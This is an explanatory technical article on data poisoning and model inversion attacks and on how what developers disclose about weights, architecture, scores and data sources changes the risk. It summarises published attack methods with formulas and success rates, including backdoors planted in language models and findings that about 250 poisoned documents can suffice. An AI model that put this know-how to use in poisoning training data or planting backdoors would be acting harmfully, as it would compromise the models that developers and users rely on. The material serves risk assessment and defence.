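# Data poisoning and model inversion: how what a developer discloses changes the risk

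## The two attacks and what each attacker needs to know

Data poisoning and model inversion are attacks on machine-learning models, the kind of program behind spam filters, face recognition, medical risk scores and chatbots. A poisoner adds or alters some of the examples used to train a model, so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. An inverter uses a finished model to reconstruct data it was trained on, or features typical of that data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated detection signatures for computer worms. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inversion attacks on neural networks, traces model inversion to a study of genetic privacy.

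Both attackers need information, and the developer often supplies it. Developers publish models, documentation and lists of data sources so that outside researchers can check the work and other firms can build on it. But a poisoner can use the same material to learn where to plant examples, and an inverter can use it to obtain the model they want to attack. How much harm a disclosure does depends on which attacker reads it and on how training works.

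### How training works and what a model returns

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula's layout, meaning which calculation feeds which, is called the architecture.

Take a mail filter that sorts messages into inbox, promotions and spam. The developer collects examples, each one a message together with its correct label, and starts from more or less random weights. For every message the filter computes one raw number per label, and these raw numbers are the logits. A standard formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

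$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for inbox, promotions and spam become confidence scores of 67%, 24% and 9%. An ordinary user usually sees only the label with the highest score.

The developer also needs a measure of how wrong the filter was on each example. This is the loss. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. If the message did belong in the inbox, the loss is 0.41; if it was spam, the loss is 2.41. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry states how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training moves every weight a small step the other way,

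$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The developer repeats this over many examples until the loss stops falling.

The rule for updating the weights does not depend on where an example came from. A message written by an attacker changes the weights through the same calculation as a message from an honest user, which is why poisoning is possible. The rule also helps an attacker attempting model inversion. Training lowers the loss on the examples in the training set, so a finished model tends to fit them somewhat better than similar examples it was not trained on, and several privacy attacks work by measuring that gap.

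Language models go through the same procedure. The correct label for a stretch of text is the word or word fragment that comes next, so nobody has to label anything by hand, and the model returns a score for every possible next fragment. Developers usually pre-train these models on an enormous scrape of the web, then fine-tune them on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoners can target either stage, since fine-tuning data often comes from many human contributors.

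Developers differ in how much of this output they return. Some return only the label, some add confidence scores, and others give the logits or, for a language model, the log probabilities of the words it might have chosen. An attacker who sees the scores can distinguish a message that scores 67% for inbox from one that scores 99%, even though both get the same label.

### Poisoning, by aim

The crudest aim is to make the model perform worse overall. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because the model becomes too unreliable to use. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. Once the filter had trained on those messages as spam, it flagged more legitimate mail, and people switch off a filter that does that. Label flipping is even simpler, since the attacker only submits examples with the wrong labels.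 However, label flipping may require a large share of the training data, and the damage shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already watch.

A targeted poisoning attack changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance and leaves the rest alone. This is easy for an attacker who controls the labels, because a few mislabelled examples close to the target can be enough. Researchers therefore mostly study clean-label poisoning, in which someone else assigns the labels and every poisoned example looks correct to a human checker. Malware detection is a realistic setting for it, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus signatures or another outside method supply the label. Since targeted poisoning changes only a few answers, overall accuracy hardly moves and routine monitoring is unlikely to catch the attack. Vassilev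 and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The first such attack, BadNets (2017), put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Of the attacks on predictive models that Vassilev and colleagues catalogue, only backdoors require the attacker to control both some of the training data and the input at the time of use. A model with a backdoor still passes ordinary tests if ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger.

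Studies report the amount of poison either as a poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned examples or documents. A hundred poisoned documents in a million is a rate of 0.01%, and the same hundred in ten million is a rate of 0.001%. Collecting more data lowers the rate but not the count, so it protects a developer only if the attack's success depends on the rate.

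In model poisoning, an attack related to data poisoning, the attacker changes the weights directly, for example in a model they then offer for others to build on. This attacker doesn't need to get poisoned data into a developer's training set, so disclosures about data sources are much less useful to them.

### Model inversion and its relatives

Fang and colleagues write model inversion as a function:

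$$\hat{X} = \mathcal{T}(f_\theta, \mathcal{D})$$

The attacker has a trained model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, prior knowledge $\mathcal{D}$ (possibly none) and an inversion procedure $\mathcal{T}$. The procedure produces $\hat{X}$, which should closely resemble the private training set $X$, which the attacker never sees. In practice, $\mathcal{D}$ is often auxiliary data, meaning public data of the same general kind as $X$, such as photographs of other people's faces.

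The two works disagree about how closely model inversion can reproduce training data. Fang and colleagues hold that it lets an attacker fully reconstruct training samples. Vassilev and colleagues say it recovers a representative of a class, an image similar in meaning to the training images, and cannot directly recover the images themselves. The second account fits the name better, but inversion in this sense can still expose people. If a face recogniser has one class per person, a representative of a class shows that person's face, whereas a representative of the class "cat" exposes nobody. Some attacks do recover training records exactly, sometimes under strong assumptions. In one that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker already knows every training record except the target record.

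Several other privacy attacks sit close to inversion, and writers often run them together.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, finding out that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they have the disease. One of the most widely used methods compares the model's loss on the record with a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples, and classifies the record as training data if its loss is lower.

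Attribute inference fills in one sensitive field of a record when the attacker knows some of the others. The standard example concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose depends partly on the patient's genes. Researchers had a linear model that predicted the dose from a patient's details, and they used it to guess the genetic marker. As Fang and colleagues set out the calculation, the attacker knows the patient's non-sensitive details and the value that the model should predict. For each possible value $v$ of the marker, they list every complete record that contains $v$, agrees with the known details and makes the model predict the known value. They weight each record by how common its entries are in the population, add up the weights, and choose the value with the largest total:

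$$x_t^* = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in \hat{\mathbf{X}}:\, \mathbf{x}_t = v} \; \prod_{i} p_i(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

The set $\hat{\mathbf{X}}$ holds the records that pass the test, and $p_i$ gives the frequency of each value of the $i$-th field. The calculation exploits a correlation that the model captured, so it would also work on a patient from the same population who was not in the training data.

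Training-data extraction gets a generative model to output passages or images that it memorised exactly or nearly exactly. If an attacker gives a language model the opening words of a text about a person, the model sometimes continues with that person's real email address or telephone number. Extraction copies something in the training set, whereas inverting a classifier usually produces only a likeness.

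Researchers do not apply these definitions consistently. Fang and colleagues call the warfarin attack the first model inversion attack, although it exactly fits Vassilev and colleagues' definition of attribute inference. Fang and colleagues also use "inversion" for attacks that make image generators output their training data. A claim that a model "resists inversion" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the attacker was trying to recover.

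Another attack, model extraction, uses queries to recover details of the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that derived unknown internal dimensions, and one layer of weights, from commercial language models by queries alone. An attacker who recovers enough of a model this way can then carry out attacks that would otherwise need the weights.

### The two threat models

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, initial knowledge and capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues supply the usual vocabulary for threat models in the AI 100-2 taxonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the current edition in March 2025 and has since acknowledged an error, which it plans to correct in a later revision.

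The taxonomy sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to disrupt the model's availability, violate its integrity (make it give the attacker's answers) or compromise privacy. For generative models it adds misuse, where the attacker wants to get around the developer's restrictions. General degradation is an availability attack, targeted errors and backdoors are integrity attacks, and inversion and all related attacks are privacy attacks. Attackers' capabilities range from controlling some of the training data to only being able to send queries.

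| | Poisoner | Inverter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | General degradation, a chosen error, or a backdoor | Training records, or features typical of them |
| Most useful knowledge | Where the next training data will come from, when the developer will collect it, what the filters discard | The weights, or failing that the scores; what kind of public data resembles the private data |
| Capability | Inserts or alters some training examples, with or without control of their labels; for a backdoor, also controls an input at the time of use | Sends queries to the model, or runs a copy of it |
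| Moment of action | Before a training run | After a training run |

Papers define the usual terms for an attacker's knowledge differently. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, while Fang and colleagues require only full access to the weights and outputs. Fang and colleagues use "black-box" both for an attacker who sees confidence scores and for one who sees only the label. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, instead classify access to logits as "gray-box", the term for everything between white-box and black-box. Whether an attacker sees scores or only the label is the distinction that matters to someone deciding whether to publish scores. It is clearer to use "white-box" for an attacker who has the weights, "black-box" for one who can query the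 model and see scores, and "label-only" for one who can query it and see only the chosen label.

| Knowledge | What a poisoner can do with it | What an inverter can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | With the training data and learning algorithm as well, calculate which poisoned examples would do the most damage | Calculate from the gradient how to change a trial input so that it looks more like the training data |
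| Gray-box: architecture or similar data, but no weights | Train a surrogate model as a stand-in, design the poison against it, and count on the effect carrying over | Use the similar data as a guide to what a plausible reconstruction looks like, if queries are also possible |
| Black-box, with scores | Probe an existing model for weak spots before its next training run | Estimate the gradient from many queries, or train a second model that turns scores back into inputs |
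| Label-only | Probe in the same way, with less detail per query | Search by trial and error for inputs that get the right label |
| No access to the model | Plant examples anyway, wherever the developer is likely to collect | Nothing |

The two attacks differ most when the attacker has no access to the model. A poisoner can still attack a model that they have never used, or one that nobody has trained yet, whereas model inversion is impossible without some access. Label flipping, for instance, is a poisoning attack that requires no view of the model. White-box knowledge also has an unusual meaning for a poisoner, because the weights that matter to them will come from a training run that has not happened yet. The early attacks on worm and spam detectors were white-box in the sense that the attackers knew the learning algorithm, the features, the training data and the existing model. Few outsiders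 know that much about a commercial system unless its developer publishes it.

### What a developer can disclose

"Openness" is too coarse a word for the decision, since a developer can publish one item and withhold the next. The separate items are these:

- The weights, as a file that anyone can download, run and modify.
- The architecture: the type of network, the number of layers and their sizes.
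- Output scores, which may be full logits, rounded confidence scores, the top few only, or none.
- Explanations, which are extra outputs that mark the parts of an input that moved the score. Hospitals and banks may want them in order to justify a decision.
- Data sources, from a general phrase such as "public web pages" down to a list of addresses.
- Collection dates, past or planned.
- Filtering rules: what the developer removes before training, such as duplicates, certain sites or text below some quality score.
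- The training recipe, meaning the learning algorithm, the order of the stages, the settings (step size, number of passes over the data) and any privacy protection.
- Successive versions of the model, which let outsiders compare one release with the next and work out how often the developer retrains.

Several of these items help both attackers, most clearly explanations. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who used explanation methods to design clean-label backdoors against malware classifiers, and Fang and colleagues describe others who recovered better images by feeding a model's explanations into an inversion attack. Data sources help a poisoner more than an inverter, because they show the poisoner where to act, while the inverter learns from them only what sort of auxiliary data to look for. Withholding an item does not always keep it secret, as the model-extraction results show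 for architecture.

### Before training and after it

In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) classify attacks by direction. Poisoning runs from data to model; inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction run from model to data. The direction determines when the attacker acts. A poisoner has to act before a training run, so they must predict which sites or contributors the developer will draw on, when, and what will survive the filters. A finished model helps them only indirectly, as a surrogate for the next one. An inverter acts after training, when such predictions are worthless, and depends entirely on access to the finished model.

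This also affects how long a disclosure stays dangerous. The date of a data collection is of little use to a poisoner once the collection is over, unless the developer collects on a regular schedule. Published weights remain a risk because anyone with a copy can try inversion methods developed later, and the developer can't recall the copies.

An attacker can sometimes combine the two attacks. Wang and Luan point to experiments in which poisoned training data made a model markedly more vulnerable to membership inference, so an attacker may poison the data first to extract information later.

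A model that is continually retrained can also be poisoned after release. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, and they list only a few documented cases. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within a day, after users had poisoned it through conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. In all three cases the attackers created the poisoned data after the first release and relied on the system to keep training on new input. Anything the developer of such a system reveals about the live model is therefore available to attackers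 before the next training run.

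## What a poisoner gains from knowing the model

To gain anything from knowing a developer's current model, a poisoner has to predict how the next training run will respond to examples they haven't planted yet. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; A\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

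The inner problem is the developer's training run, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest loss $L$ on the clean data $D$ and the poison $P$ together. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poison that maximizes their objective $A$ for the resulting model. This might be the model's overall error rate, or the probability it gives to a wrong label on one chosen image. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the poison the attacker could plausibly get into the data, for example at most 500 images, each of which looks normal to a human checker.

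The attacker chooses only $P$ and has to know or guess the clean data, the architecture, and the training recipe. For a large neural network, even an attacker who knew all of these could not solve the problem exactly, because they would have to trace the effect of every small change in a poison image through the whole training run. Practical attacks therefore replace the inner problem with one that takes less computation, and what the attacker needs to know depends on the replacement.

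### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. A nearest-centroid classifier averages the training points of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the closer average. Because training only involves averaging, the attacker can solve the inner problem by hand.

Class A has 100 training points, whose average is (0,0). The average of class B stays fixed at (4,0). The target sits at (2.5,0), which is 2.5 units from A's average and 1.5 from B's, so the classifier assigns it to B. The attacker wants it in A and adds points labelled A, all at the same spot 6 units from the origin. With $k$ of these points, A's average moves a distance

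$$s = \frac{6k}{100+k}$$

towards them. If the direction of the poison is off by an angle $\varphi$ from the direction of the target, the new distance $d$ between A's average and the target satisfies

$$d^2 = 2.5^2 - 5s\cos\varphi + s^2,$$

and the target flips once $d$ is below 1.5.

When the attacker aims exactly at the target, 20 poison points produce a tie and 21 change the target's classification from B to A. If the aim is off by 30 degrees, the attacker needs 29 points. If it is off by 60 degrees, no number is enough, because A's average never gets closer to the target than about 2.17 units. The attack can work only if the error is below about 37 degrees. Adding too many points can also make it fail. At 30 degrees off, 100 points carry A's average past the target, and the target is classified as B again.

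Someone attacking a neural network has a similar aiming problem, except that the positions depend on the network's internal calculations. If they work out the direction using a network other than the target, extra poison can make up for a small error but not a large one.

### Early attacks on classifiers

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, tracked the inner problem closely for one type of classifier, the support vector machine. It places the boundary between two classes to leave a wide gap on either side, and only the training points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. If one of those points moves slightly, the boundary usually moves smoothly, and a formula predicts how. The attack copies a real example, flips the copy's label, and then shifts the copy step by step in whichever direction most raises the classifier's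 loss on a separate set of examples.

Biggio and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data. They called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst case, adding that an attacker could instead use a surrogate dataset drawn from the same source. They measured success by overall error, which makes this an availability attack. On pairs of handwritten digits, a single poison image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These were example runs with only 100 training images, so one image was about 1% of the data.

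*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) assumes an attacker who runs the training. A user sends an architecture and a dataset to an outside firm, which returns trained weights. A malicious firm can relabel images and change the training settings, so it can poison the model with patched, mislabeled images and doesn't need to calculate subtle poison.

Gu and colleagues' poisoned traffic-sign model classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger sticker as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within about three percentage points of an unpoisoned model's. They then retrained the last layers on Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the model might. The retrained model classified 61.6% of signs with the trigger correctly, compared with 70.2% for one built on an unpoisoned model. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25%, but the detailed results show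 a drop that large only after the attacker also amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger, which reduced accuracy on clean signs too. Keeping the architecture secret doesn't protect against this attacker, because the user has to give them the architecture.

### Feature collision

Most poisoners control neither the training nor the labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack for someone who can only leave correctly labelled images where a developer will collect them. It exploits the fact that the last layer of an image classifier works on features rather than pixels. Features are a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image, and two images can look quite different to a person and still have nearly the same features.

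To get a target image $t$ misclassified as a frog, the attacker starts with a real frog picture $b$ and looks for a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2,$$

where $f$ computes the features. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps the picture close to the original frog, so that a human checker still labels it "frog", and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. When the developer trains the last layer to call this image a frog, the boundary shifts to include it, and the target tends to end up on the frog side as well.

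The attacker must be able to compute $f$, so they need the network's architecture and weights, but not the training data. Shafahi and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume an attacker has the network because developers often reuse well-known public ones. In their main test, they kept the earlier layers of one such network, InceptionV3, frozen and trained only the last layer to distinguish dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poison image among 1,801 training images, and every attempt succeeded. Average accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. But the test favoured the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image it was given, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally achievable.

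A single poison image failed on a smaller network when all its layers were trained, because training changed the early layers until the poison's features moved back among those of ordinary frogs. With 50 poison images, each carrying a faint overlay of the target, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the attacker wanted a bird classified as a dog.

### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked networks that developers train from scratch, where the features keep changing. If the attacker could insert the target into the training data with the wrong label, the gradient on that one example would push the weights the way they want. Since they can't, they make tiny changes to other, correctly labelled images so that the combined gradient on those images points in nearly the same direction. They minimise

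$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_P \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_P\|},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient on the mislabelled target and $g_P$ is the summed gradient on the poison images. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the attacker is again trying to reduce an aiming error.

Geiping and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's architecture but not its random starting weights or the order in which it would process the data. The attacker computed gradients on one network already trained on clean data. Anyone can download such a network for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. They estimated that an earlier method, which simulates several training steps, would take more than 500 days. After they altered 0.05% of the training images, newly trained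 networks assigned the attacker's label to the target image 80% of the time.

The attack's success depended heavily on whether the attacker accounted for data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting, cropping and flipping images during training. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the attack succeeded every time against a model trained without augmentation but only 32.5% of the time against one trained with it. When the attacker simulated the same augmentation while preparing the poison, the success rate rose to 91%. But augmentation is so common that an attacker would probably guess the developer used it without reading the documentation.

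A developer can't easily replace secrecy with filtering. Geiping and colleagues found that filters that flag unusual images did little better than guessing. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model, brought the poisoning success rate below 15% only when it also lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### When the victim differs from the surrogate

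*Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) argues that attackers have an advantage when a model's architecture, weights and training procedure are public. For poisoning, the best measurements of that advantage come from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which reproduced four published attacks in roughly their original settings and then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials per result.

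Besides feature collision, they tested the convex polytope attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). The attacker makes several poison images whose features surround the target's. If a linear last layer puts all of them in one class, it must put anything between them in that class too, so no single poison image has to match the target's features. The other two attacks are backdoors with correctly labelled poison: a hidden-trigger attack, whose training images don't visibly contain the trigger, and a clean-label attack, whose images carry a small patch.

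| Attack | Original setting | Common optimiser and augmentation | Victim architecture differs from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 16% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 2% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 86% |

The clean-label backdoor shows no fall in the last column because its original setting already used different architectures for the surrogate and the victim. With the common training recipe, the convex polytope attack falls from 88% to 19% according to the paper's main text, or to 12% according to its appendix.

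Feature collision also depended on the exact photograph of the target. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image left to right, the attack's success rate fell to 7%. This is a problem for an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a real object, since no two photographs of it will be identical.

Hiding the architecture protects a developer less than the table suggests, because an attacker can prepare the poison on several architectures at once. In one test, where 250 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images were poison, feature collision succeeded against unfamiliar architectures 17% of the time with a single surrogate and 69% with several. Geiping and colleagues saw the same effect. Poison made on ResNet-18 worked on 45% of ResNet-18 victims and 8% of victims with the rather different VGG11. With a mixed set of surrogates, success on VGG11 rose to 35%. The mixed set included every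 architecture they attacked, so the result applies to an attacker who can draw up a short list that includes the victim's architecture.

An attacker targeting a text classifier may need to consider only a few surrogate models. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) uses a surrogate to choose which training texts to poison. Choices made with any of three popular transformer models carried over well to the other two, while those made with an LSTM, an older design, generally worked less well on transformers. If a developer withholds the name of their transformer, an attacker can therefore use a similar public model instead.

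Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that the poison rate alone doesn't predict success. When they kept the rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Even 1% may be more than an outsider could manage. When they searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names, the most common source in each search supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes, someone who poisoned a tenth of one class would poison 0.01% of the data, a fifth of the lowest rate quoted above for gradient matching.

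### Why a public feature extractor is the easier target

Many developers download a trained network, freeze its early layers as a feature extractor, and train only a new last layer on their own data. This saves a lot of computation, but it also simplifies the attacker's inner problem. Training doesn't change the features the attacker calculated for each image, including the poison. It only fits one linear layer, and the usual methods reliably find the lowest loss from any starting point, so the attacker doesn't need to know the random starting weights. Training also can't move the poison's features away from the target's, as it did when Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers change. Fine-tuning sets also tend to be small, so a handful of poisoned images makes up a larger share of the data.

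All this depends on having the right extractor. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a later attack called Bullseye Polytope, which also surrounds the target with poison in feature space:

| Dataset | Frozen extractor, known to attacker | Frozen extractor, unknown to attacker | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |

Knowing the extractor raised the attacker's success about tenfold on both datasets. The 44% result suggests that training from scratch doesn't always protect a developer more than using an extractor the attacker doesn't know, but it comes from only 25 trials, and the attacker knew the architecture.

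When a developer fine-tunes a model, the name of the base model can help a poisoner more than a detailed description of the new last layer. If the base model is public, the attacker can use its name to get the exact function $f$ they need, even if the developer never releases the fine-tuned weights. If the developer leaves out the name, the attacker has to cover several candidates, which takes more computation and usually lowers the success rate somewhat.

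### Image and multimodal models since 2025

Researchers have since applied these methods to models that combine images with text. Li and colleagues describe *Shadowcast* (2024), which gives pictures of one subject nearly the same internal representation as pictures of another, so that a model shown the first subject describes the second. This resembles feature collision, except that the model gives a written answer instead of a class label. They also describe a 2025 attack on the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into features for the language model. The attacker alters the encoder so that images with a trigger produce the features of a different picture, which the language model then describes. Anyone who builds on such an encoder has the same problem as the user who retrained the traffic-sign model.

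Training on web captions also changes who controls the labels. CLIP, a widely used model, learns to match pictures with the text that accompanies them online. The caption serves as the label, and whoever posts the picture writes it. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) assumes an attacker who adds false image-caption pairs and has no control over training. Unless the developer checks captions against images, such an attacker may not need the disguises that clean-label poisoning requires.

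Poisoners can also target preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tests this on four open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. It counts an attempt as successful when the model gives the attacker's chosen response to a target image that was not in its training data.

Results vary a lot with the task. In *Phantasia* (2026), a trigger makes the model answer the attacker's chosen question about the image, which looks less suspicious than a fixed reply. With 1,000 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 73% of the time in question answering but only 20% in captioning, and using 3,000 samples improved neither figure by more than 0.2 percentage points. *Phantasia* calls 1,000 samples sufficient for the attacker's objective. That is fair for question answering, but the low success rate in captioning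 makes the attack a much weaker threat there.

Some recent backdoor attacks assume almost no knowledge of the victim. The attacker in *CBV* (2026) knows nothing about the architecture, weights or training procedure, and publishes a poisoned dataset for developers to download. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives its trigger from a formula based on general properties of natural images, so its attacker needs no surrogate model. According to the same paper, most of the strongest clean-label attacks still rely on surrogates or repeated optimisation, because a fixed pattern has to compete with the ordinary features that already identify a class. Keeping the model secret can therefore make a clean-label backdoor harder to build well, but it doesn't stop a developer from downloading the poisoned dataset.

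## How much poisoned text a language model needs

Developers pre-train language models on far more web text than anyone could read, and some of it may come from an attacker. A pre-training corpus can contain trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model learns to predict. A corpus of that size may protect the developer, depending on whether an attack needs a fixed poison rate or only a fixed poison count.

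### Poisoning 0.1% of the corpus

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into a chatbot through two common stages of post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is a form of preference training.

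The researchers tested four attacks, each in separate models. Three were backdoors, whose triggers were meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over a rival, or get a factual comparison wrong (such as which of two rivers is longer), for anyone who asked.

To measure gibberish, Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which comes from the probabilities $p_i$ that a second language model gives to each of the $N$ tokens in a piece of text:

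$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

The researchers counted output as gibberish if its perplexity under a second model was above 100, which means that the second model gave a typical token a probability below about 1%. After both stages of post-training, poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from an unpoisoned model's.

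The prompt-stealing backdoor and the untriggered preference also persisted, but the backdoor for harmful requests didn't. Its trigger still changed what the 7B (7-billion-weight) model wrote, but the result was incoherent. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, so the term covers both an attack that almost always produces gibberish and one that modestly shifts the model's preferences.

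A rate of 0.1% came to 100 million tokens here and would be a billion in a corpus of a trillion. The gibberish backdoor also persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens. But all the models trained on the same amount of text, so these experiments couldn't show whether a larger corpus would have required more poison.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues varied the size of the training corpus. They reused the gibberish backdoor and trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is a common estimate of what produces the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on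 half and double the usual number of tokens. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in each setting and ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is enough to make the text noticeably worse.

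The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required 0.0035% of the corpus for both models, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest, the 13B model.

The larger models were trained on the larger corpora, so they may have offset the dilution by learning more from each example. The runs with half and double the data make this less likely to be the full explanation, because success was similar with 6 billion and 24 billion tokens in models of the same size. The extra clean text probably made little difference because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model few chances to unlearn what the trigger does. Adding more of it mostly lengthens the gap between poisoned documents.

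To see whether the result held beyond gibberish, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, a 6.9B model whose developers published its code and intermediate checkpoints, from the halfway point and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the rate. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

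The same pattern held in fine-tuning, over a much wider range of dataset sizes. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the language switch through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. At all three dataset sizes they tried, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

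For the Llama runs, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the poison count. Solving for $\beta$ shows how many extra poisoned examples the attacker needs when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000:

$$\frac{\ln\ln 100{,}000 - \ln\ln 1{,}000}{\ln(1/0.86)} \approx 3.4$$

For any target success rate the formula allows, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples after a developer adds 99,000 clean ones. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would behave similarly within the range they tested, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

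The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. When GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on 1,000 examples with the smallest step size tested, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success. With steps 16 times larger, it needed 20. Knowing the step size could help an attacker estimate the number more accurately, but an attacker without that information could plant extra examples instead.

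These results don't show that 250 documents can compromise a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor before any post-training, and a model that writes nonsense after a strange phrase is more of a nuisance than a danger. Their other backdoors weakened when training continued on clean data. Further pre-training slowly weakened the backdoor that made Pythia switch languages, and 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers brought its success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose corrective examples so well.

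### A backdoor that survives to a working agent

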